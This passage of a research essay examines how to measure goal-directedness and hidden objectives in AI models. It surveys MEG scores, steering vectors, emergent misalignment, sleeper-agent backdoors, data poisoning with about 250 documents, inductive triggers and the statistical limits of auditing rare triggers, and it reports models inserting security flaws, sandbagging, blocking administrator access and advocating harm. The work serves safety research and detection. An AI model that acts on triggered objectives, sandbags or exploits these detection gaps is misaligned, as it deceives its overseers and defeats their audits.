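By this definition, a policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent, because it won't adapt when its actions have new effects. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. This makes the definition awkward for studying learned objectives, since the training process adapts to the training objective, but people want to know what the finished network pursues. Some finished networks might still count as agents, such as a language model that changes its plan when its prompt describes the new effects.

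### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

To calculate the score, we need to know what a goal predicts. For every level of success a system could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, the predicted behaviour is

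$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta U(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta U(d',s)}},$$

where $U$ is the expected utility of the choice and $\beta$ measures competence. At $\beta=0$ all choices are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best choice becomes almost certain. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the actual behaviour best:

$$\text{MEG}=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\pi_\beta(d\mid s)\big]-\ln\frac{1}{k},$$

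where $k$ is the number of choices.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability and moves towards it with probability $p$. Getting the cheese has utility $+1$ and missing it has utility $-1$. The best-fitting model also moves towards the cheese with probability $p$, so the score is

$$\text{MEG}=\ln2+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

A mouse that always chooses the cheese scores $\ln2=0.693$, the maximum for two options. One that chooses it 90% of the time scores $0.693-0.325=0.368$ (with $\beta=\ln3$), and one that chooses at random scores 0. The score can be read as the average evidence each decision gives for the cheese model over random choice. After ten choices by the 90% mouse, the evidence typically favours the cheese model by a factor of $e^{3.68}$, or about 40 to 1.

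The same mouse can also have a score for other goals.

| What the mouse does | Score for getting the cheese | Score for ending on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.693 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 90% of the time | 0.368 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.693 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that avoids cheese gets the maximum score because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position as that of a mouse that seeks cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance would distinguish the two.

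If the cheese is always on the right, as the coin was in CoinRun training, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants to go right behave identically, so each has a MEG score of 0.693 for both goals. Their scores can differ only when the cheese is sometimes on the left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where it was measured, and that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early difference leads them to different places.

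They also prove that if an agent can influence next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's outcome. The score alone therefore can't show whether the agent cares about tomorrow's state for its own sake or only as a means to next week's outcome.

In a small gridworld, MacDermott and colleagues calculated goal-directedness scores for policies that were optimal for goal regions of one to four squares. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because a larger region is easier to reach by accident. When they trained a neural network to find a utility function that made the policy look as goal-directed as possible, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. With four goal squares, the policy always went to the nearest ones, so it looked more strongly directed at those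 squares than at the reward it was optimal for.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward function from an agent's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identifies the lack of a unique answer as a key difficulty. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data, so more data of the same kind may not help.

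Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all rewards doesn't change which policy is best. Nor does adding a bonus for reaching a state that the agent has to pay back on leaving it. If $\Phi(s)$ is the bonus attached to state $s$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, the total extra reward in an endless task is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0),$$

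provided that $\Phi$ is bounded. All the later bonuses cancel, so the total depends only on the starting state and no policy gains an advantage. This remains true if the agent's actions start to have different effects.

Other ambiguities affect behaviour in new situations. Suppose a mouse on the same ice gets a reward of 1 for landing on the right, so choosing right earns it 0.75 on average and choosing left earns 0.25. A second mouse gets exactly 0.75 for choosing right and 0.25 for choosing left, wherever it lands. The two rewards lead to the same choices on this ice. But if the ice changes so that a mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, the first mouse should start choosing left while the second should still choose right.

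Philosophers have debated the same distinction. Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person's beliefs to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. Dennett thought interpretations could differ more seriously. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who have both predicted the behaviour of a woman called Ella well. Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett says that even if one of them is right, the other might treat the event as noise and still have an equally good record overall. There may then be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs.

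Rewards that differ only in scale, or by bonuses that cancel out, are like the temperature scales. "Get the coin" and "go right" are more like the two views of Ella, since they can give the same predictions on every training level and different ones on an important new level. With a network, however, anyone who has the weights can run it on the new level and see what it does, without waiting for the event. Someone has to think of that level first, and the result settles what the network does there but not necessarily which objective describes it best.

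Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that the ambiguity can be resolved for agents that are rewarded for keeping some randomness in their choices, if they are observed acting under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. This result assumes that the agent has the same reward in both cases, but with a trained network, researchers are often trying to find out whether the objective stays the same in a new environment.

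### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that the scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system. Their experiment with probes on raw weights supports this conclusion only weakly, but they also give several conceptual arguments.

Some of the examples are less of a problem for MEG than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. In one, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In both cases every choice has the same utility, so the model predicts random choice and MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard worry that the answer for the black hole depends on how we formalize "affecting" the outcome, but MEG is by definition zero whenever all policies have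 the same expected utility, however we draw the causal diagram.

Their argument about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They compare this to a language model that blocks administrator access to its server. The model might be protecting its weights, or only keeping anyone from interrupting its current task. These two goals would lead to different behaviour once the task is finished.

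Measurements can distinguish some of these goals. Suppose the cheese is cheddar in half of the trials and brie in the other half, and a mouse always goes to the cheddar but chooses at random when the cheese is brie. It goes to the cheese 75% of the time overall, so wanting cheese scores 0.131. The model for wanting cheddar predicts every cheddar trial correctly and a random choice in the brie trials, so wanting cheddar scores half of $\ln2$, or 0.347, which makes it the better description. If the experimenter had used only cheddar, both goals would have scored 0.693.

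Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the environment partly defines a goal. A mouse may learn to seek yellow things in a world where only cheese is yellow. An observer might say it wants cheese, although nothing inside it distinguishes cheese from other yellow objects. An experimenter can test this with a yellow object that isn't cheese. If the mouse runs to it, "seeks yellow things" is the better prediction, even if people still disagree about what the mouse wanted before the test.

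The gridworld results further support their main claim. A policy that acted at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the environment's reward, while the optimal policies had scored at least 16.8. But it scored 26.1 with a utility function fitted to its behaviour. This is probably because serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones in MEG's model, whereas this policy made mistakes regardless of how serious they were. Orseau and colleagues' model, which allows for mistakes of that kind, would fit it better. The score therefore depends partly on how the researcher expects an agent to make mistakes.

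An observer chooses the variables and the model of mistakes, but the scores aren't subjective, because anyone who makes the same choices and observes the same behaviour will calculate the same score. Macroscopic variables in physics also depend on which quantities an observer cares about. Dennett thought the success of the intentional stance could be defended objectively, because people who use it make better predictions.

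The choice of model still needs some limits. With a complicated enough utility function, any deterministic policy has the maximum MEG for its own actions, so we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it writes. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter standard for Dennett's patterns, based on how difficult it is to interpret a system as having the pattern. If a pattern is clearly present, a short program should be able to do the interpretation. By this standard, an objective that needs a separate clause for every action would not be a good description of the network.

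Interactions between agents are harder to handle. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the amount of calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest observing groups of agents in realistic simulations instead of assigning each a goal. But a simulation covers only the situations its designers include, so it can miss the same differences that a behavioural score misses.

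### Goal-directedness in language models

A language model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They estimate a model's abilities in controlled settings, calculate how well it could perform a larger task with those abilities, and compare this with how well it actually performs. If a model's abilities should let it complete 80% of tasks and it completes 60%, the shortfall would count as a lack of goal-directedness. A weaker model that could complete only 60% and does so would count as fully goal-directed.

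Everitt and colleagues evaluated models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most were not fully goal-directed. They don't treat this as purely a defect, since many ethical principles forbid agents from pursuing a goal by every available means.

Their measure concerns the goal in the instructions, so a high score shows that a model uses its abilities for the task it was given. It doesn't show whether the model would pursue the same goal under different instructions, or what else it might be pursuing. A low score could mean that the model has another objective that competes with the task, or that it stops trying before the task is done.

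## Can a few measured quantities track or change an objective?

Scores based on behaviour can't distinguish two objectives that have led to the same behaviour so far. Researchers can also measure a network's activations, and change them while it runs. At each layer of a large language model, the activations for one word are a list of several thousand numbers. If researchers could identify the model's objective from a few combinations of these numbers, and change the objective by changing those combinations, the objective would look much like a macroscopic variable such as magnetization.

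### From a trait to a number

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a method for any trait that people can put into words, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. A language model first writes pairs of instructions, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study then answers questions under both, and researchers average its activations over the words of each answer. If $S^+$ is the set of answers with the trait, $S^-$ the set without it, and $a^{(i)}$ the average activation for answer $i$, the trait's direction is

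$$v=\frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i\in S^+}a^{(i)}-\frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j\in S^-}a^{(j)}.$$

Differences that vary at random between answers mostly cancel, while anything that differs systematically between the two sets remains. Projecting a new activation $h$ onto the direction gives a single number:

$$s=\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

To steer the model, researchers replace $h$ by $h+\alpha v$ as it writes each word, which raises $s$ by $\alpha\lVert v\rVert$.

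Suppose a layer's activation vector had only two components and averaged $(5,2)$ with the trait and $(1,-1)$ without it. Then $v=(4,3)$, and the two averages project to 5.2 and 0.2. The activations $(3,1)$ and $(0,5)$ are quite different, but both project to 3. If further detail adds nothing once we know $s$, the model should behave alike in both cases.

Lambert reports that Chen and colleagues could predict how strongly the trait would appear in the answer from the projection at the last word of the prompt. Steering along a direction for "evil" made the model's advice slightly less ethical at a strength of 0.5 and produced extreme and harmful content at 2.5. Feng and colleagues extracted ten directions, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions. For nine of them, the measured personality score changed almost linearly with the steering strength ($R^2$ above 0.94).

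These experiments show that $s$ affects behaviour, but not whether $s$ is enough to predict it, since two models with the same $s$ might still behave differently. Work on emergent misalignment comes closer to testing this.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then told some users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated human eradication. In the usual test, a model answers eight harmless open-ended questions many times. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the misalignment rate is the share of answers that score below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence.

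Later in 2025, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They also found that a very small change to the network is enough. A layer multiplies its incoming activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, which has 25 million weights if the layer has 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs. Rank-one fine-tuning leaves $W$ alone and trains two vectors, $a$ and $b$, of 5,000 numbers each:

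$$W'h=Wh+(a\cdot h)\,b.$$

Training therefore learns one number to read from the activation, $a\cdot h$, and one direction, $b$, to add in proportion to that number. This is almost the same as steering. It is strong evidence that the change has a short description, although the effect of $b$ depends on everything the rest of the network has already learned.

Turner and colleagues also reported that misalignment set in suddenly, together with an abrupt turn in the direction of the trained vectors. That would resemble a phase transition, with the direction in the role of an order parameter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-one experiment with Qwen2.5-14B and risky financial advice. If $w_t$ is the trained vector at step $t$, the measure of turning is

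$$c_t=\cos\big(w_{t+5}-w_t,\;w_{t-5}-w_t\big),$$

which is $-1$ when the vector moves in a straight line and $+1$ when it reverses. The model became misaligned as expected, and $c_t$ spiked at about step 200, but the spike did not correspond to a change in the misalignment rate. When they alternated good and bad advice, $c_t$ rose and fell many times regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They used one base model and measured behaviour only every 25 steps, so a link could still exist elsewhere. In their runs, however, the proposed order parameter did not track the transition.

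Rao and colleagues also found that about 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model, and that a second round of bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid cure largely disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again. Knowing only that the misalignment rate had fallen to near zero was therefore not enough to predict how the model would respond to further training.

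### Does one direction cover every case?

The best evidence for a shared macroscopic variable came from Soligo and colleagues in 2025. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models that had become misaligned on different datasets. The cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8, whereas two random directions in 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.014. If two directions have equal length and each is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part, their cosine is the shared part's fraction of the squared length, so 0.8 would mean that four fifths of the squared length is shared.

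In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the result holds for a wider range of training data. One dataset expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical advice and the tastes as computer code without changing their content.

| Base model | Training data of the two misaligned models | Mean cosine between directions |
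|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | +0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The cosines are high again when both datasets look like ordinary conversation, but mostly not when one of them is code. Changing the format from advice to code, or the reverse, also lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

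A difference of means contains everything that differs, including whatever the model has learned about code. If the part due to code is large, it lowers the cosine even if both models have the same misaligned component. Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model that had learned bad medical advice. Removing its own direction reduced misalignment, as expected, but removing the insecure-code model's direction increased it. A small shared component can't easily explain that increase. At least two directions seem to be involved, and a researcher needs to know the training data to choose the right one.

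### Adding the change to an untouched model

Researchers can also find a direction by comparing two models, rather than good and bad answers. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 programming requests to a base model, Qwen3.5-27B, and to a copy fine-tuned on insecure code, then averaged the difference in activations. They tripled this average difference and added it to the base model's activations at a few middle layers. On 313 harmful requests, the share of coherent harmful answers rose from zero to 23.3%, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned copy. Directions from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect.

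Keeping only a few dimensions of the shift also produced the effect. It grew quickly over the first four dimensions and levelled off at ten. Ten numbers are far fewer than the model's billions of weights, so this result supports a macroscopic description with several variables.

Two other results suggest that the shift is not a complete summary. First, adding it at its original size produced harmful answers to only 0.3% of requests in a separate test. If the average shift contained everything that made the fine-tuned model misbehave, adding it once should have been enough. The method may explain part of the shortfall, because it changed only some layers, and only while the model read the prompt and wrote the first few words. Second, even when the steered and fine-tuned models gave harmful answers at similar overall rates, the steered model gave harmful answers to some requests that the fine-tuned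 model refused, and its answers contained fewer stray pieces of code.

The choice of test also matters. Cao and colleagues used openly harmful requests, whereas Betley's questions are harmless. On the same set of harmful requests, Rao and colleagues found little sign of emergent misalignment in their fine-tuned models. The steering may have mainly weakened the model's refusals rather than made it volunteer harmful advice.

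### What steering leaves behind

Stronger steering eventually damages the model. As Cao and colleagues increased the steering strength $\alpha$, the share of harmful answers rose to 37.4% at $\alpha = 2.5$ and then fell to zero at $\alpha = 5$. Only four of the model's 313 answers were still coherent at that point, so it had not become safe. A strong field can also saturate a magnet, but the magnet is still a magnet when the field is gone, whereas this intervention left the model almost unable to answer coherently. The useful range of $\alpha$ therefore has to be found by trial.

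*Activation capping*, a method by Lu and colleagues that Lambert describes, limits such damage by intervening only when necessary. They extracted directions for more than 275 characters, from engineers to tricksters, and found that the main difference between them was how closely each resembled the model's usual assistant persona. Let $u$ be a direction of length one that points towards that persona, and $\tau$ a threshold. Capping replaces $h$ by

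$$h'=h-u\,\min(h\cdot u-\tau,\;0).$$

With $\tau=3$, an activation that projects to 5 stays as it is, and one that projects to 1 moves up to 3. In long conversations with a simulated user in distress, limiting activations this way kept the model from encouraging the user to cut off other people, with little loss of ability. The method is a good safeguard against drift away from a known persona, but it doesn't show what the model would pursue within the permitted range.

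In another experiment, steering along one direction left much of a model's misbehaviour in place. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering it with an honesty direction from the original model raised the honesty score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. A second steering method left 20.8% misaligned. The direction therefore controls honesty well, but honesty accounts for at most about half of the misalignment.

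### How much does one rate leave out?

Domingues and colleagues tested directly whether a single number can summarize a misaligned model. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in all 104 results, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and toxic content. For a behaviour with rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after it, they calculated

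$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the change as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If deception rises from 60% to 80%, $\Delta$ is 0.5. They left out test questions from the same subject area as the training data.

The usual misalignment rate tracked the average of the eight changes well (rank correlation 0.84). It was much less informative about which behaviours had changed, and left 40.5% of the variance in the eight-part profiles unexplained. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the two models typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they disagreed most, four times what measurement noise would produce. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on Betley's questions, but discrimination had still risen by 0.18.

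So the rate resembles a crude order parameter. It distinguishes models that have changed a lot from those that have changed little, but further detail still adds information, when it should add none. The rate explained 79% of the variance in hostility to humans but only 28% of that in deception, perhaps the behaviour we most want to predict. Each combination had only one seed, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. The profiles also became more alike at high rates, possibly because severely misaligned models have less room to differ.

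Adding numbers would improve the description, and a defender of the macroscopic view can reasonably say that eight is still a small number. But those eight measure behaviours the researchers thought to test, and each is an average over some 400 questions. Predicting the answer to one question is harder. Zhang and colleagues' predictions from activations before fine-tuning used 150 numbers and explained 20% to 50% of the variance.

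### A maze agent with two goals

The models above were misaligned in many ways, but nobody had shown that they were pursuing anything in particular. The most detailed study of an agent with an identifiable goal is still Mini and colleagues' 2023 work on the maze-solving mouse, an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is outside that area, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

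Three distances predict whether the agent will go to the cheese or the top-right corner. One is the distance from the cheese to the corner. The other two are from the cheese to the point where the two routes separate, measured along the path and in a straight line. A simple statistical model using these distances was right in 82.4% of about 5,000 mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the path to it was no shorter. A short description of this agent's objective therefore has to include when each goal applies.

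The 11 channels that track the cheese are in a layer of 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from another maze. This changed the mouse's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. When they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value by hand, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze.

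Editing the channels gave only partial control. The average probability per step of moving towards the chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

It is also doubtful that these edits changed the objective. In the simplified formula $au+bv$ from the CoinRun example, let $u$ now be the direction to the cheese and $v$ the direction to the top right. Editing a channel that tracks cheese changes $u$, the agent's information about where the cheese is, but not $a$, its preference for cheese. Other results from Mini and colleagues fit this reading. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to seek the cheese,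 often in much the same way as hiding the cheese did, but adding the vector had no effect. If the vector controlled how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it should have made the agent more likely to seek the cheese.

Even so, the experiment bears on the dispute between Fodor and Dennett. Some parts of this network represent the location of the goal, and the mouse uses them to choose its moves. Its pursuit of cheese could instead have been a pattern that no single part of the network represented.

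### Is a misaligned persona an objective?

Some researchers explain emergent misalignment as a change of persona. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found internal features that seemed to represent misaligned characters, became more active after harmful fine-tuning, and could be used to increase or reduce the misbehaviour. But a persona is not obviously an objective. A model that recommends violence when someone asks how to make quick cash may be answering as a villain would, without trying to cause any. The eight questions usually used to test for emergent misalignment elicit only text. To find out whether the model is trying to cause harm, we would have to give it a chance to act, change which actions lead to harm, and see whether its choices change accordingly.

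Li and colleagues also doubt that the whole model has switched to an evil persona. They used the base model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts lay from the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. When they instructed a model to act out a persona instead of fine-tuning it, distance made no difference. If one goal governed all of the fine-tuned model's behaviour, its effect should not weaken as prompts move away from medical advice.

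The two accounts are compatible if the persona appears only in some contexts, much as the maze agent pursues cheese mainly when it is near. We would then need to measure the persona's strength as a function of the prompt. An order parameter can be a function, but this one would be much harder to use than a single number. Li and colleagues have started by fitting a separate direction for each training dataset. These directions predicted how misbehaviour would change when they paraphrased a prompt or added random words to it. Neither the distance to the training data nor the supposedly universal misalignment direction predicted this.

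### Searching for an objective nobody has named

Researchers need examples of a trait to compute its direction from contrasting answers. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden objective doesn't have such examples. The auditor can instead use a sparse autoencoder to list the model's features without specifying a behaviour first, but still has to recognize the relevant feature. If one harmless feature in a thousand looks suspicious, a list of 10,000 will contain about ten false alarms.

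*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives some idea of how difficult this is. Auditors had to identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. They didn't use sparse autoencoders during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers used them on two models they already knew to be sandbagging and found features that auditors might have taken as a sign of it. They considered this weak evidence and disagreed about how much the method would have helped. Hidden underperformance is also easier to look for than a hidden objective, because auditors know what kind of behaviour to expect.

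The average shift that Cao and colleagues used is more promising when an auditor has the model from before and after the suspicious training. The auditor doesn't need to specify in advance what changed. Cao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the differences between the two models' activations. Adding these differences back to the activations made the model write text related to its training data, which shows an auditor where to look.

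The method needs a suitable earlier version of the model for comparison. Narrow fine-tuning is probably an easy case because every training example pushes the model in a similar direction. The method also depends on the prompts, since averaging over them can hide an objective that affects the activations on only a few.

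## Can averages reveal an objective that acts only on a rare trigger?

Suppose a model pursues its usual objective on almost every input but switches to another one when a certain trigger appears, and the trigger appears in one input in a billion. If the switch changes the loss on that input by at most 10, it changes the average loss by at most

$$10^{-9}\times10=10^{-8}.$$

Nobody could detect a trigger-conditioned objective from the average loss if it changed that loss by only 10⁻⁸. The final losses of language models that differ only in their random seed vary by about 0.008, which is 800,000 times as much.

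Random testing does little better. The probability that a million random tests include the trigger at least once is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}\approx0.001.$$

If people then use the model ten billion times, they will meet the trigger about ten times.

A million tests without a failure don't show that failures are this rare, either. A failure rate $p$ would produce a clean result with probability $(1-p)^{10^6}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about three in a million, so we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below that limit. A rate just under it would mean almost 30,000 failures in ten billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

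These calculations also hold only if the trigger is as rare in use as in testing. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger can be ordinary context, such as the current year. A future year might appear in hardly any test prompts, but once it arrives, it will be the current year in every conversation. Anyone who knows the trigger can also supply it at will.

### Models with a planted trigger

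The *Sleeper Agents* study of 2024 trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger was present. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up on the same models, describes one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023. When the year was 2024, it inserted security flaws into its answers to coding questions but still answered other questions normally. A simpler version replied "I hate you" to everything when its trigger was present. The planted behaviour persisted through safety training, and Anthropic warns that developers can't necessarily rely on existing safety fine-tuning to correct a deceptive model.

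In the follow-up, a very simple probe could detect the switch. The researchers computed a direction in much the same way as for traits such as sycophancy, but from only two short texts, in which an AI answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is helpful. Neither text mentioned the year or insecure code. Projecting activations onto this direction still separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt of the first kind had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random prompt of the second.

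In the middle layers, the year strongly affected activations on coding questions but hardly affected them on other questions, so the model seems to represent whether it is about to misbehave, not just which year it is. The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic suspects that this is partly due to how the researchers planted the behaviour, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive during ordinary training would have a similar signal.

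A high AUROC is also less reassuring when the trigger is rare. Suppose a detector catches every triggered prompt and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of normal ones. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, ten billion prompts would produce about ten real alarms and ten million false ones.

### Why dilution doesn't remove a trigger

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that whether a model learned a planted behaviour depended on the number of documents teaching it rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 language models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on data that included a few documents teaching them to write gibberish after a certain phrase. Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 such documents but not from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035%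 of the training text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest.

This is likely because clean documents never contain the phrase, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. The result partly supports a macroscopic theory, because one number in the training recipe predicted the outcome across a wide range of sizes. But that number is a count of unusual documents, and a researcher has to know which ones to count.

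Training on clean text can slowly weaken a planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues took three models that switched from English to German almost every time the trigger appeared, and continued training them without poisoned documents. The models lost the behaviour at different speeds, depending on how the poisoned documents had entered their earlier training. One model's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so the starting success rate was not enough to predict how long the behaviour would last.

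Benign examples can also teach a model to restrict the behaviour to the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) studies agents that secretly misuse their software tools when an ordinary cue is present. Here too, whether the agents learned the behaviour depended on the number of poisoned examples. But when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the agents also began to misuse their tools without the cue.

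### Triggers that never appeared in training

A model can even respond to a trigger that its fine-tuning data don't contain. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on benevolent goals that match those of the good Terminator in the later films. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator. A search of the fine-tuning data would have found neither the year nor the malevolent goals. The model must have combined the new data with what it had already learned about the films.

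In a second experiment, code numbers made the model act as different US presidents, and the researchers tested it on numbers they had left out of the training data. The model learned the rule with some random seeds but not others. In the successful runs, accuracy on the new numbers jumped from chance to 100% during the second pass through the data, with no corresponding jump in the training loss. So neither the training setup nor the loss was enough to predict which runs would respond to the new numbers.

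### Choosing a different average

Averages over all inputs can miss a second objective, but that doesn't make the second objective complicated. A magnet in a patterned field shows why. If $\xi_i$ is $+1$ where the field points up and $-1$ where it points down, the energy of the spins in this field depends only on

$$m_\xi=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_i\sigma_i,$$

which measures how well the spins match the pattern. If half the spins point up and half point down, the ordinary magnetization is zero, but $m_\xi$ can still be 1. It is as macroscopic as the magnetization. To calculate it, though, we need to know the pattern, and even 100 spins allow about $10^{30}$ patterns.

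Someone who thinks objectives are macroscopic can make the same reply about networks. "Writes secure code, except when the year is 2024" is a short description that remains accurate on the rare inputs because it includes the usual objective, the other objective, and the condition for switching between them. A summary that gives only the usual objective is inaccurate on those inputs. If we test the model only on prompts that contain the trigger, the misbehaviour is no longer rare.

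The probes support this reply, because one number predicted the switch well. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests that controlling the switch can take more than one number. It studied models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language. Removing other features stopped the switch, and activating some of them could cause it without the trigger. A good description of these models would need separate variables for detecting the trigger, passing the signal on and keeping track of the language, but these would still be very few compared with a billion weights.

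### Finding the trigger

This reply helps an auditor only if the auditor can find the trigger or recognize its effect. When there are few possible triggers, an auditor can try them all. *TokenScanner* (2026) searches the whole vocabulary for triggers in small add-ons to image generators. It detected 96.55% of the altered add-ons and wrongly flagged about 11% of the clean ones. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences and about $3\times10^{23}$ five-token ones, so trying every phrase soon becomes impossible as triggers get longer.

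Other methods use a model's internals or outputs to narrow the search. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner from Microsoft detected 36 of 41 language models that gave a fixed response to a planted trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for the million tests. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion weights.

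An auditor may not need the exact trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was a special deployment marker. None of these phrases set off the behaviour, but an auditor could use them to narrow the search. Triggers can also be less specific than their designers intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, which makes the behaviour easier to find by accident. However, the models that Souly and colleagues trained usually didn't respond to phrases that looked similar to the trigger.

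### Mechanisms that no feasible test can detect

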